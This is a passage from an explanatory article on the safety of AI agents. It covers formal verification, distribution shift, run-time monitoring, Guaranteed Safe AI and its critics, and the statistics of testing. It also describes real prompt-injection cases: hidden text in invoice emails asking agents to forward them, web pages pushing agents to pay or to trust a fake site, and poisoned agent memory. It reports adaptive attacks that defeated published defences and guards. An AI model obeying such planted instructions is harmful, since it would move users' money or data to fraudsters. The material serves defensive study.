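The email in this example came to the agent, but an agent can also fetch text, so its environment is larger than the inbox. If the agent opens a link in the invoice, the linked page enters the prompt, and that page may link to others. The fraudster then also has some control over what the agent reads next. An attacker can even control the length of the input. Google found a site with hidden text meant to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading because it sends an endless stream of text. A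 harness has to cut such a page off at some point, and that cut-off keeps the set of possible inputs finite.

Many agents also store notes for later use. Syed and colleagues warn that this memory can carry compromised information from one session to the next. Suppose the agent reads a forged email on Monday and notes that a supplier has changed banks. On Friday the bookkeeper asks it to pay that supplier. Friday's session contains only the bookkeeper's request and the agent's own note, but the money goes to the fraudster. An environment model that classed the agent's notes as trusted would miss this attack. To cover it, the engineer has to distrust anything the agent wrote after reading untrusted content, which may soon be most of the memory in a long-running agent.

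### Checking input against a grammar

Engineers can reject any input that does not fit a description, instead of predicting what will arrive. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Bratus and colleagues, 2013) sets out a systematic version of this idea, called language-theoretic security. It traces many security failures to programs that begin to act on an input while they are still checking it. An attacker can carefully build an input that pushes such a program into states its programmers never intended, and so in effect program the machine through its input.

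Their remedy starts with a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which inputs are valid. A small program called a recogniser checks the complete input against the grammar before any other code acts on it, and rejects any input that does not match. The grammar should be as simple as the task allows, because no recogniser can give a correct answer in every case for sufficiently complicated input languages.

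For example, a company could accept invoices only as a form with three fields: a six-digit supplier number, an amount with two decimal places and a date. A recogniser for this form needs only a few lines of code, and it lets only valid forms reach the payment program, whatever strangers send. It therefore enforces a closed-world assumption for that program. But a stranger can still submit a valid form requesting payment for goods that nobody ordered, just as the malicious star tracker's false readings could pass a range check.

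Ordinary prose has no comparable grammar. Linguists have written large formal grammars of English, but people send messages with spelling mistakes, missing words, pasted tables and two languages in one sentence, and a bookkeeper expects an agent to handle them. A recogniser strict enough to be useful would reject many of these real messages.

A perfect grammar of English would not solve the problem either, because fraudulent requests can be grammatical. "Please forward this invoice to accounts" is a normal thing for a colleague to write. Whether an agent should comply depends on who wrote it and what the bookkeeper wants, and the sentence includes neither fact. The programmer of the three-field form decides in advance what each field can cause. When the input is prose, the model works out what the words ask for, and it is useful because nobody had to list the possible requests beforehand.

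Wording alone is a poor guide to whether a text is a prompt injection. When Google researchers searched the web for phrases common in prompt injections, most of the matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, security articles and educational posts about the subject. The researchers then used Gemini, Google's language model, to judge the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure may still miss injections with unusual wording.

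Grammars do help at the level of characters. A harness can delete invisible characters and text in microscopic type before the model receives an email. This does little harm, since hardly any legitimate email needs them, although the invisible characters in the Microsoft case are also used in the emoji for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. This filtering would have removed the hidden sentence from the bookkeeper's invoice, but the fraudster could then put the request in the visible text. The bookkeeper might notice it there, but the model would still receive it.

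### Attacks seen in use in 2026

An environment model has to include malicious texts that reach agents, even if they have caused no losses. Most of the evidence about these texts comes from companies that sell protection against them, which have a commercial interest in the threat. These companies collect web pages and emails but seldom see what other people's agents do after reading them. Their reports are therefore good evidence that people attempt such attacks, but a poor basis for estimating how often the attacks succeed.

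#### Web pages

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests for AI systems to stay away. A small number aimed to steal data, and others tried to delete the files on the user's machine. Most of these looked like experiments by individual website owners and seemed unlikely to work. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, so Google could not measure injections there.

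The security company Forcepoint ran a similar search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites. This suggested to its researchers that some of the people writing the injections were using organised tools.

Unit 42 is more alarmed and writes that attackers are now "weaponizing" the technique. Its main example, from December 2025, is a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, with hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked against an ad-checking system in use, so the example is better evidence of what attackers want than of what they have achieved.

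The payment-seeking pages are better documented. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as documentation for programming software. It was filled with search terms so that agents looking for help would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 licence as the way to fix an error and explained how to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. The site showed human visitors the same payment options. Zscaler traced related websites through an account with ten software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

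Zscaler then built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, but no real money, and ran it with 26 language models. Four of them made the payment, two from Meta's Llama family and two Gemini models, all older than the best models of late 2026. The agent had no spending limit, because the testers wanted to measure the greatest possible damage. The test shows that the page could work on some agents, but not that any agent in real use paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger sums than the page asked for, and Zscaler thinks these may have come from earlier frauds.

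A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden claims that it was the official address. None of the 26 models accepted it as official when the genuine site was available for comparison. Without the genuine site, one model accepted it when it appeared among other web sources, and a different model did so when it appeared alone. Whether the page deceived a model thus depended on what else was in the prompt, which an environment model that described each page separately would not capture.

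#### Emails

Many of the early email attacks targeted the software that screens messages. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) reports that almost all the injections Sublime Security had seen in use tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. One researcher told IT Brew about a few dozen emails in a single week that contained innocent-looking text in tiny type, apparently for the same purpose, but the researcher had not seen the tactic work.

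By October, some phishing emails targeted AI assistants as well as people. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an analysis of these emails by the security company Barracuda. A password-protected attachment led the person to malicious software or a theft of login details. If the person overlooked the email, hidden text could make an AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article mentions no confirmed victim.

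In the invoice campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026, the senders went further and asked AI agents to act. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails, which went mostly to financial controllers. The senders posed as chiefs or co-founders of the recipient's own organisation. The emails contained invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity company, a discount about to expire and a forged earlier conversation. In invisible characters, the senders asked any AI agent to forward the message, with its attachment, to an accounts-payable address.

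That address was in the target organisation's own domain, so a rule against sending mail to outsiders would have allowed the forwarding, and the invoice would have reached the accounts department from a colleague's mailbox.

Sublime Security tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent reports no case of a deployed agent forwarding the invoice or an organisation paying it.

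## Distribution shift and attempts to model an open world

Agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. Suppose a company tests an agent that buys train tickets for its staff, and the agent makes a wrong purchase in 0.1% of the tests. A year later, the booking sites have new layouts, the railways have new fares, and the staff ask for journeys that the testers never tried. The agent's error rate may no longer be 0.1%, even though its program hasn't changed.

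### Changes in the pages and changes in the right response

The mix of web pages an agent sees can change while the right response to each page stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, testers who worked in June saw hardly any cancellation notices, but in December snow and strikes fill the booking pages with them. In both months, the agent should respond to a cancellation by choosing another train.

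In concept shift, the pages stay the same but the right response to them changes. Suppose the "Continue" button on a booking site used to open an order summary, and the site's owner changes it to charge the card immediately. The page the agent reads does not change. Previously, the agent could safely click "Continue" on three trains to compare their final prices, but doing so now buys three tickets.

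### How far a failure rate can rise

The total variation distance between the old and new mixes of inputs gives a simple bound on the damage from covariate shift. This distance is the largest difference, over all possible sets of inputs, between a set's probability under the old mix and its probability under the new one. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no input in common.

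Let P be the old mix, Q the new one, d(P, Q) the distance between them and F the set of inputs on which the agent fails. Then

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + d(P, Q)

This holds because F is one of the sets in the comparison, so its probability can rise by at most the largest difference. If the agent failed on 0.1% of the old inputs and the distance is 0.05, it fails on at most 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the new ones.

The table shows how the ticket agent could reach that limit. It assumes that the pages within each kind have not changed.

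| Kind of booking page | Share in the tests | Share a year later | Failures on such pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 85% | None |
| With a discount code | 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| With a subscription box already ticked | 0% | 5% | All |

In the tests, the agent fails on 1% of discount pages and on no others, so its failure rate across all pages is 0.1%. A year later it still makes those errors, and on 5% of pages it also buys an unwanted subscription because it leaves a pre-ticked box ticked. If it had unticked the box every time, its failure rate would have stayed at 0.1%, even though the distance between the test pages and the later pages would have been the same. The bound therefore gives the maximum failure rate but does not predict the actual one.

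More careful testing before deployment hardly lowers this ceiling. An agent that failed on 0.001% of the old inputs could still fail on 5.001% of the new ones. To guarantee a failure rate below 0.2% for the original agent, the engineers would need to know that the distance was less than 0.001.

The bound also assumes that F stays the same, which concept shift violates. If the "Continue" button starts to do something different but the pages look the same, the distance between the old and new pages is zero, yet the agent starts to fail. Engineers can fix the formula by pairing each page with its right response and measuring the distance between the old and new mixes of pairs. If the right response has changed on 40% of the pages, that distance is at least 0.4.

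### Why nobody knows the distance beforehand

Before deployment, the new inputs do not exist. Engineers can collect some once the agent is in service, but even then the distance between two mixes of text is hard to estimate. Suppose every page on a site shows the current year in its footer. On 1 January every page changes, so no new page is identical to an old one and the distance jumps to 1. The ceiling on the failure rate is now 100%, although the agent probably works as well as it did on 31 December.

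Grouping the pages into kinds, as in the table, avoids this problem but hides any change within a kind, so it can lower the distance but never raise it. If the share of discount pages stays at 10% while their wording changes, the grouped distance does not reflect the change, and the agent may fail on the new wording. A small grouped distance therefore gives no ceiling unless the engineer also assumes that the mix of pages within each kind has not changed.

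An AI system can itself cause distribution shift. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate under the same conditions is then probably below one in a million miles (for 95% confidence, the bound is about three in a million). But once human drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the bound may no longer hold. The paper advises developers of powerful AI to assume that distribution shift will happen, partly because using such AI tends to create new situations.

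Much published work on safety guarantees assumes that there is no distribution shift, or makes similar assumptions. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. They give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that links a theorem to a real machine. They also found that researchers seldom state their assumptions about neural networks explicitly and often describe those about sensors too vaguely, so an engineer may have to work out what an assumption is before checking it.

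### Recognising unfamiliar input

Engineers may be able to detect a shift that they could not predict. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike those in the training data, so that the agent can stop or ask a person. Its developers have plenty of familiar inputs to train it on, but no representative sample of unfamiliar ones.

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when a program can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They required that, given enough examples, the program come close to the best detector available to it, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that no learning method can meet this requirement in several cases, including when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

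Overlap is a problem because the training examples are the same whatever comes later. Suppose the notice "Tickets are valid on any train today" appears on a few familiar pages. If no unfamiliar page later contains the notice, the best detector lets it pass. If most pages with the notice later come from a new kind of site that the agent cannot handle, the best detector flags it. A program that has seen only the familiar pages has no basis for choosing between these detectors.

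Fang and colleagues also found narrower conditions under which learning succeeds. Their theorems allow for detectors that work against particular kinds of shift, but not for one that an engineer could rely on against all of them.

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose an agent reads 200 pages a day, one of which is unfamiliar, and its detector catches 95% of unfamiliar pages but also flags 5% of familiar ones. It will raise about 11 alarms a day, about 10 of them false, so the user may soon stop reading them.

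Unfamiliarity is also a poor sign of danger. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag a page with a harmless new footer, but even a perfect one would pass the page with the altered "Continue" button, which is completely familiar.

### Monitoring assumptions at run time

Seshia and colleagues propose a more specific check than familiarity. While designing the system, engineers would look for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to guarantee the safety property, and the system would check them continuously in service. Ideally, the engineers would find the weakest sufficient assumptions, since weaker ones hold more often. But the system must also check them quickly, and a human operator should be able to understand them, so the engineers may have to settle for stronger ones. By 2017 the researchers had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

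The water tank shows that a monitor also needs time to act. The tank's proof assumes the water never rises more than 3 cm a second, and an engineer could check this with a flow meter that signals the valve to close as soon as the inflow exceeds that rate. Suppose the inflow jumps to 4 cm a second right before a level reading, when the water is just below 93 cm. The meter reacts at once, but the valve takes two seconds to close. By then the water has risen another 8 cm, to almost 101 cm, and the tank overflows even though the meter worked correctly.

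If the inflow can jump to *r* cm a second, the peak stays below 93 + 2*r* cm. The flow meter protects the tank against inflows of up to 3½ cm a second, compared with 3⅓ without it. A faster valve would help more. An agent's monitor has the same difficulty with irreversible actions, such as sending an email, because it has to detect the broken assumption before the action takes place.

#### An aircraft on a taxiway

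*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automatically derives a monitor for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and an ordinary controller uses the estimates to steer. The network is too large to verify, and nobody can model every change of light that might affect the images.

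The researchers therefore model only the controller and the aircraft's motion, leaving the camera and the network out of the proof. They compute which sequences of position estimates are certain to keep the aircraft on the taxiway. This gives them the weakest assumption about the network that is sufficient for safety, so a network is safe in this aircraft if and only if it satisfies the assumption. At run time, a monitor checks the network's estimates against the assumption.

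The most permissive version of the assumption refers to both the aircraft's true position and the estimates. But the software may have no access to the true position, which is why it needs the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also compute a version that refers only to the estimates. This version is stricter because it has to reject any sequence of estimates that would be unsafe for some possible true position, so the monitor may raise an alarm when the aircraft is in no danger. The researchers use the network's past errors to calculate how often the monitor would find a violation, so that developers can judge whether it is too restrictive to use.

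#### A dry road and an honest message

A self-driving car's braking distance depends on the grip between its tyres and the road, so a proof that the car stops in time might assume that the road is dry. The car can check this assumption fairly well. Water makes the wheels slip and changes how the road reflects light, whether it came from rain or a burst pipe. Engineers can calibrate the sensors on roads they know to be wet or dry. The sensors will still make mistakes, such as missing a patch of ice around the next bend, but the engineers can measure how often and leave a margin.

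Suppose a proof about the bookkeeper's agent assumes that each message is honest. A supplier who has changed banks and a fraudster posing as that supplier can send the same sentence, "Please use our new account from now on." The sender's intentions and the owner of the account differ, but neither is in the text. A language model could estimate how honest the message is, but the agent would have nothing to compare the estimate with, just as the aircraft has no access to its true position. The bookkeeper may discover the truth only when the real supplier complains about a missing payment. A fraudster can also rewrite the message until the estimate is favourable, a problem that does not arise with a wet road.

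Even an honest supplier can mistype an account number, so honesty would not be enough. The bookkeeper needs to know whether the account belongs to the supplier. The agent's harness can easily check a narrower fact, whether the account number matches the one in the company's records. But every supplier who really changes banks will fail this check, and a person will have to phone them.

Run-time monitoring can help a language-model agent when engineers can replace an assumption about meaning with one about recorded facts. No such record exists for many of an agent's tasks, such as judging whether a review is fair or a complaint is justified.

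### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and Skalse's 17 authors, who include Seshia, have a more ambitious plan for environment models. They call it Guaranteed Safe AI, and it has three components:

- a world model, which predicts how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

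These components correspond to E, Φ and the verifier in the earlier notation, but the world model has a larger role than the tank's environment model. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, while safety often depends on the consequences of those outputs. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on what happens to a person who follows it.

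They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people can test against models from science |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models with probabilities, which human experts have audited in full |
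| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The safety property must hold in every possible world |

Neither level 0 nor level 5 uses a world model, but level 0 relies on assumptions that nobody has written down, whereas level 5 makes none. One system can combine several levels. The paper suggests that engineers might describe a sensor at level 5, but it does not expect that rigour for social behaviour. Where an AI system deals directly with users or the economy, the paper suggests that people may be unable to write an accurate model by hand, so a machine would have to learn or generate it.

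#### Uncertainty and hostile people

The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty comes with probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can justify assigning a probability. The inflow in the tank model had Knightian uncertainty, since it could vary in any way up to 3 cm a second.

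Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand, and they note that such a model would amount to a general artificial intelligence. They propose instead to specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to prove that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. The proof also covers hostile people if the set includes what they do. For example, when an AI system translates software from one programming language to another, the world model would state what an attacker can and cannot do.

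For an agent that reads public email, however, a set that covers everything hostile people might send has to include nearly every possible text. The engineer is then back to the model that allows any text, and leaving out the probabilities does not make it easier to prove anything about the bookkeeper's invoices.

A model may also have a small probability of being wrong at each step. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, this probability is at most ε and the proof covers *n* steps, so the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps, 74% for 300 and 37% for 1,000. A single request to an agent can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the errors would have to be very rare. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which for web pages is about as hard as estimating the distance between old and new inputs.

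#### Is the world too complex?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer this objection partly by arguing that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that anyone can write a sufficient set for a given system.

They also argue that a dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But a planner needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, and it can choose one whose consequences are easy to predict. A verifier has to cover everything the environment might do, so a model that is accurate enough for planning may be far from adequate for verification.

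The proposal adds a monitor that would compare the world model with what happens in service, and a simpler backup system that would take over if the two disagreed. A self-driving car cannot just switch off in traffic, so the backup has to bring it to a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a full set of driving rules for situations the model covers, and a smaller set of core rules for everything else. Developers could also approve a system for a limited period and require a new proof before extending the approval.

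#### Models that an agent learns as it works

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that agents keep revising their world models and proofs after deployment. According to Delgrange, existing methods for verifying a system while it learns make strong assumptions that fail in open-ended settings. Some need an accurate model of the dangers beforehand, and others do not scale to large problems.

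In the paper's example, a warehouse delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe. But forklifts also use the shortcut, and the robot has hardly any experience of it. A verifier that tracks where the model has enough data would mark the shortcut as uncertified.

If the robot meets something entirely new, a language model would write a small program describing how that part of the warehouse seems to behave. A verifier would check the program and return any errors for correction. The verifier can find contradictions in the program or violations of the safety rules, but it cannot detect that the program leaves out a forklift. Only observation can reveal the omission, and the robot may first observe the forklift by colliding with it. Delgrange presents the scheme as a research agenda and acknowledges that the generated programs may be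 inconsistent.

### Critics of the proposal

Andrew Dickson published the best-known objections to the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers formally checked the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but they proved only that it would run as designed, not that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the program. Dickson expects guarantees about AI systems to cover, at best, rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods.

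The fullest reply is *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the proposal's supporters. It accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model need not be exact, because an over-approximation is enough.

The two sides disagree about whether this method extends to hard cases, such as a machine that makes DNA to order and must never produce a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating the whole human body. The reply proposes a cruder test that would check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, much as the cautious engineer's assumption about the pump ruled out a safe tank.

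Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, considers the biology for such proposals far out of reach, and in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what they require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The cruder test needs much less than a simulation of the body, but still needs reliable predictions of how proteins interact. The reply concedes that the full scheme is too hard for current technology.

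Dickson also accuses the supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works for the British research programme described below, answers that the safety specification can contain probabilities. He is right, because the proposal's definition accepts either a proof that harm is impossible or a bound on its probability. But this does not answer the deeper objection, because a bound of 1% depends on the world model just as a bound of zero does.

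#### People and language

The reply describes the approach as best suited to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It concedes that the approach does not look promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. The approach also fits poorly where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, and both difficulties apply to an email agent.

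One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build an over-approximation of human psychology. As with email, a model that allows people to do anything would be accurate but too broad for most useful proofs. Another critic called the idea that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". The same critic said run-time monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but this is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while its assumptions hold, and the monitor checks whether they still do.

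#### Verifying a program and verifying its effects

Steve Omohundro, one of the 17 authors, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He proposes that engineers design systems from the start so that their safety can be proved, rather than try to verify arbitrary software. They would concentrate on infrastructure such as cryptography and computer hardware.

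Another commenter, who also favours verified software, pointed out that programmers can prove a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, because that is a fact about the program. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet, because the messages it sends might be normal and the proof would have to include every system that might receive them. Both requirements are meant to prevent damage, but only the second needs a model of the rest of the world. Some useful rules for agents are like the first, because they concern only what the agent itself does.

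#### Whether AI can build the models

Dickson accepts that AI will make proofs easier, but expects little help with writing the models and specifications until AI is so advanced that the help comes too late. According to the reply, AI assistants should speed up that work too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding surprising consequences of a specification. The reply still calls for human experts to audit the result, because an AI that wrote the whole model unsupervised could build its own mistakes into the proof.

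This limits how much cheaper proofs can help, because the human audit of the model remains.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest practical test of these ideas is a £59 million British research programme that began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that supports risky research, funds it. Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

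The programme originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It would develop specialised AI systems for writing models and proofs, then apply them to physical systems. Its leaders hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks each output against a specification.

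The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the work on specialised AI and moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for writing and checking models and proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without the programme's help.

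The programme then moved its main applications from physical systems to cybersecurity and cancelled a planned call for further physical projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes this to the pace of AI progress. The programme had hoped to show that a restricted form of access was much safer than a general chat interface while developers might still have kept high-risk AI from general release. By 2026 that was no longer possible. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026, adds a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, writing that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

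The new plan still includes tools for modelling uncertain physical systems and for checking at run time whether observations agree with the model, so these reasons should not be read as an admission that world models are impossible. Existing physical projects could continue to their scheduled end. For one of them, on the supply of medicines, researchers have interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

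Still, the change postpones the hardest test. Cybersecurity is among the more favourable fields for formal verification, because much of a program's environment consists of other programs with known interfaces. Ammann reports that in an earlier American programme, verified components withstood expert attackers on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. Those proofs took a great deal of human labour, and the aim of the current programme is to find out how much of it AI can take over.

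ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from protecting code on Android devices to containing AI agents. Containing an agent may not require modelling everything it reads, since some of the necessary proofs can concern only the software around the agent.

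## Adaptive attackers and what test results can show

A company can test its agent even without a usable environment model. Suppose it gives the bookkeeper's agent 3,000 emails and the agent handles all of them safely. This supports a precise claim about the agent's failure rate if later emails come from the same distribution as the test emails, but an attacker's emails don't come from that distribution.

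### What 3,000 runs without a failure prove

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails on an email, and suppose the test emails are *N* independent draws from one distribution. The agent then passes every test with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is large, a clean result is very unlikely, so the testers can rule out every *p* that would make it less than 5% likely. The largest *p* they cannot rule out satisfies

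(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*N*

By the rule of three in statistics, after 3,000 clean runs the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Confidence here means that an agent with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time.

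One failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The bound also holds only if the testers notice every failure. If they overlook half of the agent's harmful actions, the bound for a report of no failures rises to 0.2%.

Testers must double the number of runs to halve the bound. This soon becomes impossible for systems that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years. By the rule of three, they would need three times as much testing, with no failures, to show with 95%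 confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could estimate reliability by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to below 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific methods can justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

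An office agent is easier to test than a flight computer because it receives fewer inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that the million years of testing would fall to about 16 months if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. But they add that someone has to judge whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

### How an attacker changes the calculation

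The rule of three bounds the average failure rate over a distribution of texts, but an attacker needs only one text that works. Suppose one email in a million always makes the agent forward private files. A test of 3,000 random emails has a 0.3% chance of including such an email. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three bounds the average failure rate at 0.1%. The actual rate is 0.0001%, far below that bound, yet an attacker who finds one of these emails succeeds every time.

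A fraudster can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1%, this gives:

| Attempts | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The last row is the rule of three in reverse. To keep an attacker's overall chance of success below 5% across *n* attempts, a developer needs a failure rate below about 0.05/*n*, and showing this takes about 60*n* clean runs. For 1,000 attempts, that is about 60,000 runs.

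Real attempts are not independent, mainly because attackers learn from their failures. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. An attacker can get similar feedback from an agent's reply to a failed attack. An adaptive attacker designs an attack against a particular defence and revises it after each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

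Differences between tasks can have the opposite effect. Suppose attacks on half of an agent's tasks succeed 10% of the time, and attacks on the other half never do. The average success rate is 5% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has succeeded on about half of the tasks. If every task had the same 5% rate and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have succeeded on over 99% of them.

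Outcomes are also linked across users, because many people run the same model. Suppose a fraudster sends one text to 1,000 agents, and such a text has a 0.1% chance of working on any given agent. If the agents respond independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them obeys. If they all respond alike, that chance is 0.1%, but if one obeys, all 1,000 do.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

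Researchers often test defences against a fixed collection of known attacks, such as the one in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo to test a simple defence in which a second language model removed suspicious instructions from each tool's output before the agent read it. The attack success rate, the share of attacks or attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal, fell from 58% to zero. They concluded that benchmarks of this kind need stronger attacks.

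In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The team included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develops Claude. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method that seemed most likely to work. In the automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best ones to propose more. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

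| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds protective wording, marks out certain text or repeats the user's request | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% for all three |
| Guards | Separate programs inspect each text and pass or block it | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Secret checks | Test the agent in a way the attacker is not expected to know about | 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knew its design; the other failed in every trial |

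Two of the prompting defences had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks as low as 1%, but adaptive search raised the attack success rate above 95% for both. Against one of the trained models, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Many of the attacks that passed the guards looked like ordinary workplace notes, and a guard strict enough to block them would also have blocked many harmless messages.

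Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, however much computation that took. The automated attacker also received the guards' confidence scores, which a real attacker may not see. The human contestants had only limited information and still beat every defence they faced. The rates cannot be compared between defences because the researchers did not test every defence on the same tasks.

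On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because there were hundreds of them and only one algorithm. Automated attackers have improved since then. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its program GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

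A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker did not find one. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that no test can prove a defence robust. An adaptive test gives a lower limit on what a better attacker might achieve, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate for typical inputs. Neither gives developers the upper limit they need on what attackers can achieve.

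### Google's tests of Gemini

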